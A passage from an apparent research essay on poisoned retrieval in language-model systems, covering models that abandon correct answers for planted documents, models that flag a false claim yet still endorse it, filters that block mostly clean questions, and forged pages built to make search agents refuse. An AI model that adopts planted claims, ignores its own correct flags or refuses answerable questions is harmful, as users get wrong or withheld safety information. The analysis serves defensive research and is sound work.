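The model's own knowledge is another possible reference, and researchers have studied for years how models weigh it against documents. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou asked six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news. Each model answered first from memory and then with a document in which the researchers had often changed the answer.

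When a model's first answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the wrong answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, both followed it 90% of the time. Both cases need testing because a model that ignored every document would get a perfect score if all the documents were false.

The models followed the document less often when they had been more confident in their first answer, and when the document's value was further from that answer. This is sensible, but it makes a subtle error more likely to mislead them than an absurd one. Checking doses against a table of maximums doesn't have this weakness, since it catches a dose 20% over the limit as easily as one ten times over.

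*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) also looked only at questions that its two models could answer from memory, and found that the models abandoned correct answers more often as the share of false text rose.

Asking a model to check for conflicts may just exchange one kind of error for another. Chen, Qian and colleagues paired each of 2,250 questions with a clean context and an altered one. Their prompt has the model extract the document's answer, give its own answer, compare the two, identify the premise that causes any conflict, and resolve the conflict. The prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 63% to 78% with altered contexts but lowered it from 85% to 67% with clean ones. The harmonic mean of the two scores was 72% with or without the prompt.

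The prompt seems to have made the model less likely to rely on any context, true or false. If the model could have distinguished the false contexts, the prompt should have helped with those and done little harm to the rest. Without any context, the model answered only 45% of the questions correctly, so its memory was a poor reference for many of them.

### Failing to decide and failing to act

A flagged endorsement can come about in two ways. A model that calls 10,000 IU safe "on balance" may have weighed the sources and picked the wrong one, so that its recommendation follows from a mistaken judgment. Or it may have identified the planted claim as false and recommended the dose anyway, and only then has it failed to act on a detection.

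Let R mean that the model has correctly identified the false source. Then

P(endorse) = P(not R) × P(endorse | not R) + P(R) × P(endorse | R)

The first term covers failures to decide, and the second failures to act. Measuring how often a model acknowledges a conflict doesn't separate them, because the model can acknowledge one whether or not R is true.

Some evidence suggests that failures to decide are common. Cattan and colleagues compared ordinary prompts with prompts that told the model the true type of conflict. For conflicting opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on responded appropriately 36% of the time without this information and 88% with it. The model could evidently write a suitable answer once it was told the type of conflict.

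For outdated and false information combined, the same help raised the rate only from 74% to 80%, or about four answers. This fits the distinction, since knowing that some source is wrong doesn't tell the model which one. It doesn't prove it, though, because many of the remaining errors on outdated information were unnecessary hedges. The overall benefit was also smaller when Khatri and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Giving the model the true type raised appropriate responses from 88% to 95% according to one automated judge and from 91% to 97% according to another.

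Other results suggest that ignorance doesn't explain the whole gap. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, warned five open models that the context might be misleading and told them to put factual correctness first. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% correctly without documents but only 42% with false ones. Across all five models and three sets of questions, 58% of answers followed the false context.

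Jin and colleagues could recover many of the lost answers by changing how the model chooses each token. Their method compares the model's usual probabilities with those from two other prompts, one that tells it to follow the document and one that omits the document. In simplified form, the new probability of a token v is

p(v) ∝ p_usual(v) × (p_document(v) / p_memory(v))^λ

A negative λ moves the answer towards the model's memory. When the two sources conflict, the method sets λ using the user's instructions and the model's confidence with each prompt. Qwen2.5-14B's score rose from 42% to 77%, but its scores fell by 3–6 points on three sets of questions with correct documents.

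The right answer was therefore available to the model, but the usual way of generating text often suppressed it. This does not show that the model had classified the document as wrong. It may have treated the document as a legitimate update, which is often the right thing to do, and nobody recorded which classification it made.

Chen, Qian and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model's verdict controls its answer. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning stating that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the context completely. With their conflict-checking prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on altered contexts fell from 78% to 28%, while the accuracy of three Claude models barely changed.

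Gemini's answer seems to have depended heavily on what it had just written, so correcting a bad verdict might well correct the answer. The Claude models' answers seem to have depended on something else, which would make their written reasoning a poor guide to their answers. But the inserted sentence combined a false statement with a resolution to trust the document, and either part could have caused Gemini's collapse.

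A model's stated judgement may also differ from the one that guides its choices. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, then compared the replies with the models' choices when those sources conflicted. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the replies and the choices significantly favoured opposite sources. Asking a model for its verdict in a separate question is therefore an unreliable way to measure R.

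A better experiment would control the model's verdict within a single response. The model would read one true document and one planted one, name the false document or state that it can't tell, and then answer. In a second version, the researchers would replace its verdict with the correct one before it continued, without adding any instructions. Let E₀ be the endorsement rate with the model's own verdict and E₁ the rate with the correct verdict inserted. Then E₁ estimates how often the model fails to act on a correct verdict, and E₀ − E₁ estimates how much of the endorsement comes from failing to identify the false document. If endorsement fell from 40% to 5%, for example, most of the original endorsement would be a problem of judgement.

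In a third version, the inserted verdict would be that the true document is wrong. If the model's answers stayed the same, the written verdict would not be determining them, and a low E₁ would need another explanation. The questions should cover both fictional and familiar facts, because a model can answer questions about familiar facts from memory, whatever the verdict.

The result would affect the choice of defence. If E₁ were high, a mechanism that enforced the model's own verdicts could prevent many endorsements. If E₁ were low, enforcement would mostly make the system act on bad verdicts more reliably, and the system would need better evidence about which source to believe.

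## What follows when the detector and the writer of the answer are the same model

The comparison with intrusion detection also assumes that nothing forces a model to heed its own flag when it answers. A flag doesn't guarantee a safe answer, but it may still have some effect, because the model reads it while writing the rest.

### A model's flag as a reference monitor

A model's flag meets none of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, which must check every request, resist tampering, and be small enough for analysts to verify.

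Models often don't produce a flag. In the vitamin D experiment, Yu and colleagues counted acknowledgements in 12–51% of runs, depending on the model, and in 4–22% when they ignored the word "however". The Reconcile-First prompt raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B to 99% (214 of 216 runs). A reference monitor that left 2 requests in 216 unchecked would still fail Anderson's test, because an attacker could look for whatever caused the exceptions. Software could withhold any answer that lacks a verdict on the documents, but then the software would be enforcing the check, and the verdict could still be wrong.

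The text the model is judging can also influence its judgement. Korn's stronger attack planted text that discredits the genuine sources, and some of the false sentences in the vitamin D experiment stated that all contrary studies had been debunked. Such text gives the model a ready explanation for any conflict it notices. A reference monitor also reads requests from malicious programs, but it looks up the permissions in a separate table, so nothing a program writes in its request for the payroll file can change the clerk's row. A language model reads its instructions and the attacker's text in one sequence. The attacker can't alter the model's parameters but can still succeed if the right wording changes the verdict.

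Researchers also can't verify that the model will flag every planted claim, because they can study parts of the network but can't examine the whole. GCOS, the operating system that Anderson considered far too big to verify, had at most 300,000 instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model by current standards, has more than 20,000 times as many parameters, though a parameter isn't equivalent to an instruction.

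A flag that fails Anderson's test can still be useful. An in-line sensor with an incomplete list of signatures misses some attacks but still stops many others. How useful a model's flag is depends on how strongly it affects the words after it.

### The attention contamination argument

Text in a model's reasoning can greatly change its answer, as it did when Chen, Qian and colleagues inserted a denial of any conflict into Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning. A correct flag might have a similarly large effect in the other direction, though perhaps not in the Claude models, whose answers barely changed after the denial.

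The *Cordon-MAS* argument about planted text, which Yu and colleagues call attention contamination, has four steps:

1. To judge whether a token is suspicious, the model has to attend to it.
2. Attending to the token changes the model's hidden states.
3. Later layers carry the change forward to the words that the model writes.
4. So no instruction in the prompt can remove the influence of planted text.

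The first step is right for a model that judges the documents in the same call as it answers. The second is also right for standard models. An attention head, one of many in each layer, turns a score sᵢ for each token into that token's weight in the average:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₜ))

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so no prompt can bring a weight to exactly zero.

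The third step is less secure. Yu and colleagues describe the hidden states as convex combinations, which are weighted averages with non-negative weights that add up to one. That is true of a single head's output, but the model then combines the heads using learned numbers that can be negative, adds the result to the position's previous state, and puts it through a further network that is not a weighted average. One head can therefore subtract what another has added. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but a planted token's share of the attention doesn't determine its effect on the final state.

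If planted text influences an answer whenever the model would have written anything different without it, Yu and colleagues are probably right that no prompt can rule influence out. But by that definition, a model that adds "one of these documents makes an implausible safety claim" has also been influenced, and the warning improves its answer. The attacker needs the model to endorse the planted claim, which is a much more specific effect.

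A small invented example shows the difference. Suppose the answer has reached "10,000 IU a day is" and the next word will be "safe" or "unsafe". Treat the model as a single attention head, and let each piece of text push it towards "safe" by a fixed amount: +4 for the planted document, −2 for the genuine documents, and −5 for a flag that names the planted document as unreliable. Then

score = 4 × α(planted) − 2 × α(genuine) − 5 × α(flag)

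and the probability of "safe" is 1 / (1 + exp(−score)).

| Case | Weight on planted text | Weight on genuine text | Weight on flag | Score | Probability of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted text | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2.00 | 12% |
| Planted text gets little weight | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | −1.70 | 15% |
| Planted text gets a lot of weight | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | +0.40 | 60% |
| The same, after the model writes a flag | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.30 | −1.22 | 23% |

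In the second row, the planted text has some influence, but "unsafe" is still much more likely than "safe". A model that always picks the most likely word would answer the same way with or without the planted text. A model that samples words according to their probabilities would write "safe" about 35 more times in every 1,000 answers, which could matter for a widely used system.

In the last two rows, the flag reverses the likely answer even though the planted text still has a weight of 0.28. The same mechanism prevents the model from completely ignoring either the planted document or its own flag.

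A small weight can still be harmful. If the planted text pushed by +60 instead of +4, a weight of 0.05 would raise the probability of "safe" to 75%. So we can't tell from the weights alone whether the text is dangerous. An attacker can also try many wordings to find one with a strong push.

Yu and colleagues call their argument informal because a proof would have to cover every possible instruction and every pattern of attention across many layers. But the formula for the attention weights already shows that they can't be zero, whatever the instruction. The gap seems to be the unproved claim that a positive weight must lead to some harm, and the example shows that it need not.

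The paper also supports its argument by citing the 24% success rate of attacks against CoT-Detect, its prompt for finding contradictions. But the argument implies only that some influence remains, so a success rate of 1% or 80% would fit it equally well. The experiment shows that one prompt left a substantial risk with one model.

Software could go further than a prompt by blocking all later tokens from attending to a flagged document, which would set their attention weights on it to exactly zero. Even then, the flag and anything else the model wrote after reading the document could pass on some of the document's influence.

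### Two readers or one

In network security, the detector and the machine it protects are usually separate, and attackers can exploit the differences between them. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, pointed out that a passive detector has to predict how a server will handle each packet, and often lacks the information to do so.

Suppose a detector looks for "phf", part of a known attack on web servers. The attacker sends the letters p, x, h and f in separate packets, but limits how many routers the x packet can pass through, so that it reaches the detector but expires before the server. The detector reads "pxhf" and finds no match, while the server reads "phf" and runs the command. Ptacek and Newsham call this insertion. In the opposite trick, evasion, the detector discards a packet that the server accepts, and misses part of the attack. Ptacek and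 Newsham tested four of the most popular detection systems of the time, and all four were vulnerable to both.

Some of these flaws were mistakes that a vendor could fix, such as failing to verify a checksum. Others could not be fixed within the detector alone. For example, when two fragments of a message overlap and contain different data, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, whereas Linux sometimes used the newer. A detector that doesn't know which operating system the server runs can't tell which command the server will carry out. Ptacek and Newsham call such a case ambiguous, meaning that the detector needs a second source of information. A model with two conflicting documents has a similar problem, since the documents alone may not show which one to believe.

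A separate detector for a RAG system can have the same kind of mismatch. It may be a different model from the writer, or it may receive the page in another format. In *BrowseSafe++*, changing the format changed detection rates considerably. If one model flags and answers in a single call, it uses the same tokens for both, so an attacker can't show the detector one text and the writer another.

The disadvantage is that the detector and the writer may now make the same mistakes. The chance that a planted claim gets past both is

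P(missed and believed) = P(missed) × P(believed | missed)

Suppose the detector misses 20% of planted claims, and the writer would accept 20% of them. If the errors are unrelated, 4% of the claims get past both. If both fail on the same claims, 20% get through, and the detector prevents nothing. A model with no training data on vitamin D toxicity, for instance, has no basis for flagging the planted document or rejecting it.

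Asking the same model again may not help. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a survey of errors in reasoning models, warns that agreement among repeated answers is weak evidence when they all share a false premise.

The overlap may be smaller for injected instructions. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, the models missed the injections they followed at a similar rate to injections in general. If the same injections had deceived the models in both tests, the first rate would have been much higher. But the tests used separate prompts, so they are only a rough guide to a model that flags and answers in one call.

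Using different models as detector and writer could make their errors less similar but bring back some of the mismatch. Yu and colleagues raise the same worry about similar errors in *Cordon-MAS*, in which separate copies of one model extract claims from the documents and audit them. They didn't test a mixture of models, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Ptacek and Newsham also pointed out that a passive detector is fail-open, meaning that when it crashes, traffic keeps flowing without protection. An unassisted flag fails the same way, because if planted text keeps the model from raising the flag, the model still answers.

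### Monitoring and control in people

The terms "monitoring" and "control" come from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided thinking into an object level, such as learning a list of words, and a meta-level that contains a model of that activity. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta-level, as when a student judges that they don't know a word well enough yet. In control, it flows the other way, as when the student decides to keep studying the word.

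Nelson and Narens's framework allows for a "spylike mechanism", which has information about a system but no control over it. Their example is a time traveller who isn't allowed to affect history. A probe that reads a model's hidden states fits this description, as does a separate call's verdict that no software acts on. But a flag in the answer can affect the words that come after it. Nelson and Narens likewise thought that people's reports about their own thinking, though imperfect, could serve as input for changing their behaviour.

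The borrowed terms don't fit poisoned retrieval perfectly, because the student monitors their own memory, while a model that detects a conflict between two documents is evaluating something outside itself. A closer equivalent would be a model that detects that it is about to rely on a source it has already rejected.

A result that Nelson and Narens describe also shows how hard it is to separate monitoring from control. Students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would remember everything. They later recalled only 49%. They may have overestimated how well they knew the items, which would be a failure of monitoring, or they may have stopped before they felt sure, which would be a failure of control. The same uncertainty arises when a model notes a conflict and then recommends 10,000 IU.

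People can also keep using information after learning it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual experiment, in which participants read 10–15 short statements about an unfolding event. In a well-known version about a warehouse fire, an early statement implies that someone stored flammable materials carelessly, and a later one corrects it. Participants who remember the correction still tend to blame the materials when they explain the fire. Warning them beforehand does not eliminate the effect.

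Some participants may have remembered the correction but doubted it. Others may have drawn conclusions from the original claim before they saw it corrected. Johnson and Seifert's *Memory and Discredited Information* describes an older explanation of this kind, in which people can't find and revise every inference they based on the claim. A similar problem arises in long conversations with chatbots, because removing a planted document doesn't remove the model's earlier answers that relied on it.

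For people, it seems to matter when they learn how credible a source is. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, gave 435 participants a news report about dead fish and the closure of a waterworks. The report first blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals, then retracted the accusation. Each statement came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. When participants learned the source before reading the statement, an accusation from a journalist had a more lasting influence, and a retraction from a journalist reduced that influence more. When they learned the source only afterwards, its credibility had no effect on their judgements.

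Hey and colleagues also asked participants during the story what they thought had happened. Their answers largely accounted for the effect of credibility, which supports the theory that people build a mental picture of events and then revise it incompletely. The rival theory is that people fail to recall the retraction when they need it, but this does not easily explain why late information about the sources made no difference.

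Language models have a loosely similar limitation. In the standard design, the numbers a model computes for a document depend only on that document and the text before it. A later flag can't change those numbers, but it can change how much the model uses them. A warning before the document could change both. Warnings are therefore worth testing in both positions, but the human result may not carry over, because the participants had to rely on memory while a model still has the whole text available.

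Hey and colleagues note that corrections work better when they include another explanation of the event, although even then the misinformation often keeps some of its effect. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an eye-tracking study, found that explicitly reminding readers of the original claim significantly reduced its influence, probably because the reminder made the discrepancy clear. If models behave similarly, "the claim that 10,000 IU carries no risk is wrong, because high doses can damage the kidneys" should work better than "some sources conflict".

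These experiments show that language models aren't the only systems that use discredited claims, and that a more specific correction can reduce the problem without keeping the text from the reader. They don't explain why language models do this, since the causes could be quite different.

### Training and longer reasoning

Developers may not need a separate mechanism if they can train a model to act on its flags. Nothing in the mathematics of attention prevents a model from learning to give a flag decisive weight. Longer reasoning might also help by letting the model decide which source is wrong before it answers.

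The large differences between models on injected instructions in *BrowseSafe++* are encouraging. No separate mechanism enforced the models' flags, so the differences presumably come from the models and their training. But GPT-5.5, one of the best at resisting fixed injections, did much worse once the attacker could keep rewriting them. Training that works against familiar attacks may therefore leave a model vulnerable to many others that an attacker can find.

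Models can also revise a hypothesis when evidence clearly contradicts it. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) tested seven models on 69 experimental results that favoured one hypothesis over another. When the researchers supplied each hypothesis's prediction, six of the seven models interpreted the results and revised contradicted hypotheses with perfect or near-perfect accuracy. Accuracy fell when the models had to work out the predictions themselves, and fell further when they ran the investigation.

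In those tests, the models mostly acted on a contradiction once someone had made it explicit, but they had more trouble working out what the evidence implied. This supports the idea that many apparent failures to act on evidence are failures to decide what it means. The models also made the opposite mistake, revising without good reason in 5–13 of the 43 cases where a result favoured neither hypothesis. Training them simply to respond more strongly to apparent conflict could make such unwarranted revisions more common.

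The evidence from *CausalT5k* (2026) is less favourable. Its questions contain flawed causal arguments, such as a claim that leaves out a confounder (a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect). Five models identified the flaw in 77–91% of cases, but in roughly half of all cases they identified it and still gave a final answer that didn't fit the diagnosis. Llama 3.3 70B identified the flaw in 91.2% of cases but failed to act on it in 49.5% of cases, which is more than half of the flaws it identified.

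This result is closer to the monitoring-control gap than most of the experiments on retrieval, because the diagnosis is correct and comes from the model that gives the answer. The main doubt is whether a model that names a flaw has understood it. "This may be confounded" is a stock remark about causal claims, and a model that made it about every argument would score well on detection. Llama 3.3 is also an old model, so the result doesn't show how a current reasoning model would perform.

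Reasoning can help more when the model has information about reliability. *ReliableRAG* (2026) describes a system that breaks documents into simple factual statements, links them into several possible chains of reasoning, and uses reliability to help choose which chains to keep. With Mistral-7B writing the answers, one version of the system became slightly more accurate on HotpotQA questions as the share of misinformation rose. But the system selects the evidence before Mistral writes the answer, so this result doesn't show that Mistral learned to act on claims it had flagged itself. The system also depends on reliability ratings that an attacker could try to manipulate.

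What developers reward also matters. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) examines the philosophical problem of an agent that holds a belief against its own verdict on that belief. It finds difficulties both in letting the verdict override the belief and in rewarding the agent for making the two agree. A model rewarded for agreement could achieve it by dropping the flag. If it recommends 10,000 IU and writes that its sources agree, it is consistent, but the user is worse off than if the model had flagged the claim and still endorsed it. Training would have to reward correct answers, both on questions where the sources have been poisoned and on questions where they conflict for innocent reasons.

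Some methods train a model, or a critic that monitors it, to choose between answering, checking further and abstaining. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* notes that their coverage depends on how well they estimate what the model knows, and on whether a detector trained in one setting works in another. Monitors that read a model's internal states can intervene early, but they work only for the model version they were built for, and they add no outside evidence about the facts, so an answer they flag still needs to be checked.

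Experiments that intervene inside models could show whether the flag itself drives the answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compares two directions in the hidden states of four models, where a direction is a way of changing many of a state's numbers together. One direction distinguishes real from invented entities, and researchers can use the other to change the model's behaviour. In Gemma, the first direction separated real from invented entities perfectly, yet the model usually made up facts about the invented ones. Qwen declined to answer about 40% of the time, and Llama declined outright.

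The two directions are nearly perpendicular in every model, but this doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that detecting and acting are separate computations. A layer can read a signal along one direction and write its output along another, so one signal can cause another even when their directions are perpendicular. Llama's cosine of 0.20, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, is also about ten times the typical value for two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions. Gemma's behaviour does show that information can be available inside a model without leading to the right answer, though Llama's shows that this isn't inevitable.

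Activation patching tests causes more directly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses it to study instructions not to say a particular word, which can backfire. For 250 prompts, the researchers copied activations from a run without the instruction into a run with it, one layer at a time, and measured how the probability of the forbidden word changed. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on models that flag a planted claim.

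*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter criterion that would suit flags well. Researchers often damage a step in a model's reasoning and check whether the answer gets worse, but almost any damage might do that. The paper instead uses interventions with a known target answer and checks whether the model switches to it. For vitamin D, researchers could change the model's internal representation from "the planted document is wrong" to "the medical warning is wrong" and check whether it switched to recommending the high dose. If the recommendation stayed safe, a developer could not judge the model's safety from its flags.

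## False alarms and the cost of acting on every flag

If models don't reliably act on their flags, developers could have software remove a document or withhold an answer whenever anything raises an alarm. The main difficulty is that when attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. The comparison with intrusion detection is strongest on this point because the problem is arithmetical and doesn't depend on the technology.

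### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site with a few dozen computers. It produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which affects ten records. The base rate, meaning the share of records that belong to an intrusion, is

P(I) = (2 × 10) / 1,000,000 = 2 in 100,000

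The site's security officer wants to know how likely an alarm is to be real. If A stands for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

Here P(A | I) is the detection rate and P(A | not I) is the false alarm rate. Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records. Then

P(I | A) = 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 2/3

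so about 66% of alarms are real. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which still sounds excellent, the share falls to about 2%. Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so the site has 100,000 events a day, and the officer gets about 100 false alarms for at most two real ones.

Improving the detection rate barely increases the share of alarms that are real. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that catches only 70% of intrusions still produces alarms of which 58% are real. The false alarm rate matters much more because it applies to nearly 100,000 harmless events, while the detection rate applies to only two intrusions.

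Axelsson acknowledged that the frequencies were assumptions. A longer version published in 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, compared the required false alarm rate with published test results. Several detectors had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be real at such a site. The best signature detectors came close to the required rate, but it was unclear whether they would do as well outside the tests.

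### The same calculation for retrieval

There don't seem to be reliable figures for how often ordinary retrievals include poisoned text, so the base rate here is illustrative. Suppose 1 retrieval in 10,000 is poisoned and a detector catches 90% of poisoned retrievals.

For false alarm rates we can use *BrowseSafe++*, in which Chen and colleagues tested detectors on clean copies of attacked web pages. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score of the general-purpose models, flagged about 14% of the clean pages. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector that the researchers trained for this job, flagged 1.35% when it read the pages as HTML. In a million retrievals, these rates would give:

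| | 14% false alarm rate | 1.35% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Poisoned retrievals flagged** | 90 | 90 |
| **Clean retrievals flagged** | 139,986 | 13,499 |
| **Share of alarms that are real** | 0.06% | 0.66% |

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000, or 150 times lower than BrowseSafe-Guard's best result.

These false alarm rates are for detecting injected instructions, not false claims. They come from copies of pages that had contained injections, so ordinary pages might set off fewer alarms. But 1.35% is the lowest figure available, and BrowseSafe-Guard's rate was 7.4% when it read the same pages as Markdown. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged about 4% of clean pages but missed more attacks, while Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 21–28%.

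A small test by Khatri and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often alarms about false claims would be right. Gemini 3.8 Flash reported misinformation in 50 of 96 cases with a planted source and in 3 of 96 without one. At those rates, if 1 in 10,000 cases had a planted source, about 0.17% of its misinformation reports would be right. If the system treated every reported difference between sources as an alarm, only 0.03% of alarms would be real.

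The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate of poisoning. If 1 retrieval in 100 were poisoned, 6% of alarms would be real at the 14% false alarm rate and 40% at the 1.35% rate. If 1 in 10 were poisoned, the figures would be 42% and 88%. Attackers choose their targets, so the base rate may be close to zero for most questions and quite high for a few, such as which brand of supplement to buy.

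Benchmarks usually contain a far higher share of attacks than a working system would encounter, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. Half of the pages in *BrowseSafe++* contain an injection. The detector in *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) gives each answer a trust score and sets its threshold at the 10th percentile of the scores for clean samples, so it should flag about 10% of clean samples. About 15% of the test samples are poisoned. If the detector caught 90% of poisoned samples, 61% of its alarms would be real in this test, but only 0.09% would be real if 1 in 10,000 samples were poisoned.

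Chen and colleagues started with roughly 603,000 pages that a classifier in a working browser agent had flagged over about a year. They added a sample of pages that matched certain suspicious text patterns, removed duplicates, and had three models vote on the remaining 1.09 million. Only 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, got enough votes to count as containing an injection. Judging by those votes, even if the classifier had flagged all 58,036, only about one in ten of its flags would have been right.

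### What a false alarm costs

Axelsson was concerned with an officer with limited time and patience. Software can act on 13,499 false alarms without fatigue, so a low share of real alarms doesn't by itself rule out automatic blocking. The decision then depends on how much harm each mistake does.

Let p be the share of alarms that are real, H the harm from letting a poisoned answer through, and C the cost of withholding a good answer. If every poisoned answer that gets through does harm, blocking on every alarm is worthwhile on average when

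p × H > (1 − p) × C, or H / C > (1 − p) / p

At a false alarm rate of 1.35%, acting on every flag is worthwhile only if the error it prevents would be at least 150 times as bad as an unanswered question. At 14%, the error would have to be about 1,560 times as bad. A toxic dose of vitamin D could easily be 150 times as bad as an unanswered question, but a wrong release date for a film probably isn't.

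Removing a document usually does much less harm than withholding an answer. Suppose the system retrieves ten clean documents and the detector checks each one separately, with independent errors. If a single flag blocks the answer, a 1.35% false alarm rate per document blocks 13% of answers, and a 14% rate blocks 78%. If each flag removes only the flagged document, the model still has an average of 9.9 documents at the lower rate and 8.6 at the higher rate.

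Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CleanBase* that wrongly removing clean documents often does little harm. Their method scans a collection before anyone asks a question and removes groups of at least three documents that are all unusually similar to one another, since attackers often plant several versions of the same text. In one test, this cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 97% to 6%. Removing clean documents along with the planted ones made a negligible difference because the rest of the collection repeated their content.

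In their example, they planted 500 documents among 2.68 million clean ones, so a detector with a false alarm rate of just 0.1% would remove about 2,680 clean documents, over five times the number planted. Most of its alarms would be false, but the collection would lose only a thousandth of its clean documents. A clinic's wiki may have much less to spare. If its only three pages on vitamin D limits are near-copies of one another, the filter could remove all three.

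*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to each question. Its filter retrieves ten documents, groups them by similarity, and removes the most suspicious group of three or more. Groups are treated as more suspicious if they are large, tightly clustered and relevant to the question. In tests with five planted documents per question, the filter wrongly removed 0–10% of clean documents, depending on the attack and the question set. The rate could be higher when nobody is attacking, because the filter removes at most one group and may remove a planted group instead of a clean one. The paper does report that answers remain useful when the retrieved documents are clean.

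A system can also treat a flag as a reason to check further. Suppose every alarm from a detector with a 1.35% false-alarm rate triggers a second check that is just as accurate and makes independent errors. The second check would confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms but only 182 of the 13,499 false ones, raising the share of alarms that are real from 0.66% to 31%. The gain would be smaller in practice, because two checks of the same text tend to make some of the same mistakes.

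*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses a similar trade-off in computer networks. Acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring all of them makes the detector useless, so the paper calculates how long to wait before acting. In simulations, a simplified version of the resulting policy did better than several rules often used in practice.

### A filter that blocked mostly clean questions

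The calculations so far assume that a flag is at least more likely when there is an attack. That was not always true of TrustRAG, a defence that scores documents by how well they agree with other sources. Yu and colleagues tested it in *Cordon-MAS* and counted the questions it left unanswered:

| Question set | Clean questions blocked | Poisoned questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 46% | 6% |
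| Natural Questions | 36% | 24% |
| HotpotQA | 34% | 8% |
| FiQA | 14% | 18% |
| MS MARCO | 5% | 5% |
| **Mean** | **27%** | **12%** |

On SciFact, a block was evidence that the question had not been poisoned. If half of all questions were poisoned, only 12% of the blocked ones would be. The filter also barely reduced the attack's success rate on SciFact, from 62% of questions with no defence to 60% with TrustRAG.

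Yu and colleagues write that TrustRAG "consistently" blocks more clean questions than poisoned ones, but it blocks more poisoned questions on FiQA, and the two are equal on MS MARCO. They suggest that it penalises unusual but legitimate statements while letting well-written poisoned text through. Another possibility is that some clean questions went unanswered because the retrieved documents contained no clear answer. The planted document would then reduce refusals by supplying one, which would make a hard question look easy.

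The test is limited because each set had about 50 questions and Yu and colleagues were comparing TrustRAG with their own system, which itself declined 40% of clean questions. But the gap on SciFact, roughly 23 questions against 3, is too large to be chance. If a developer made this filter's decisions binding, most of the decisions enforced would be mistakes.

### Refusal as the attacker's goal

Blocking also gives attackers a new way to suppress information. If a planted contradiction is enough to make the system refuse to answer, an attacker can hide the warning about vitamin D without getting the system to endorse high doses.

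*Machine Against the RAG* (2024) demonstrated an early form of this attack, in which a single "blocker" document makes a system refuse a particular question. One method of writing such documents required only that the attacker could send questions to the system. These documents were easy to detect, however, and the paper left open whether an attacker could write natural-looking ones that contain no explicit instructions.

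In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) come close to answering that question. They tested search agents based on five models with 300 questions that require combining facts from several documents, and inserted a forged page with a wrong answer into the search results. A program wrote forgery strategies and revised them after comparing successes with failures. One strategy was to make two contradictory claims about a person's profession seem equally credible.

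An automated judge read each agent's reasoning and sorted the outcomes into four kinds:

- **Adoption:** the agent used the forged page as evidence, even if its final answer happened to be right.
- **Paralysis:** the agent noticed a contradiction caused by the forged page and refused to answer.
- **Refutation:** the agent explicitly rejected the forged page and answered correctly.
- **Neutral:** the forged page had no influence.

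The judge seems reliable, since two human annotators agreed with it on 96 and 97 of 100 cases. The table below shows results averaged over the five models and three question sets, before the agents received any warning about the attacks. FactSwap and AuthChain are older attacks. FactSwap replaces the answer in a genuine document with a similar but wrong answer, and AuthChain uses a document tailored to the question.

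| Attack | Adoption | Paralysis | Correct without using the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 82% |
| FactSwap | 9% | 12% | 64% |
| AuthChain | 51% | 5% | 41% |
| Evolved strategies, first round | 27% | 48% | 20% |

Wang and colleagues don't tabulate refutations separately. Since a refutation requires a correct answer, the refutation rate in the last row can't have averaged more than 20%.

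AuthChain mostly deceived the agents, whereas the evolved strategies mostly made them refuse. Much of this is due to the agents' instructions, which forbade them to use their own knowledge or to judge which document was more credible, and told them to refuse if the documents clearly contradicted each other. The 48% result is therefore a fairly direct test of the rule that every flag blocks the answer, but it doesn't measure how often search agents would refuse by default. The paralysed agents had no monitoring-control gap, since they noticed the conflict and refused, as the prompt required, but the attacker still kept the user from getting an answer.

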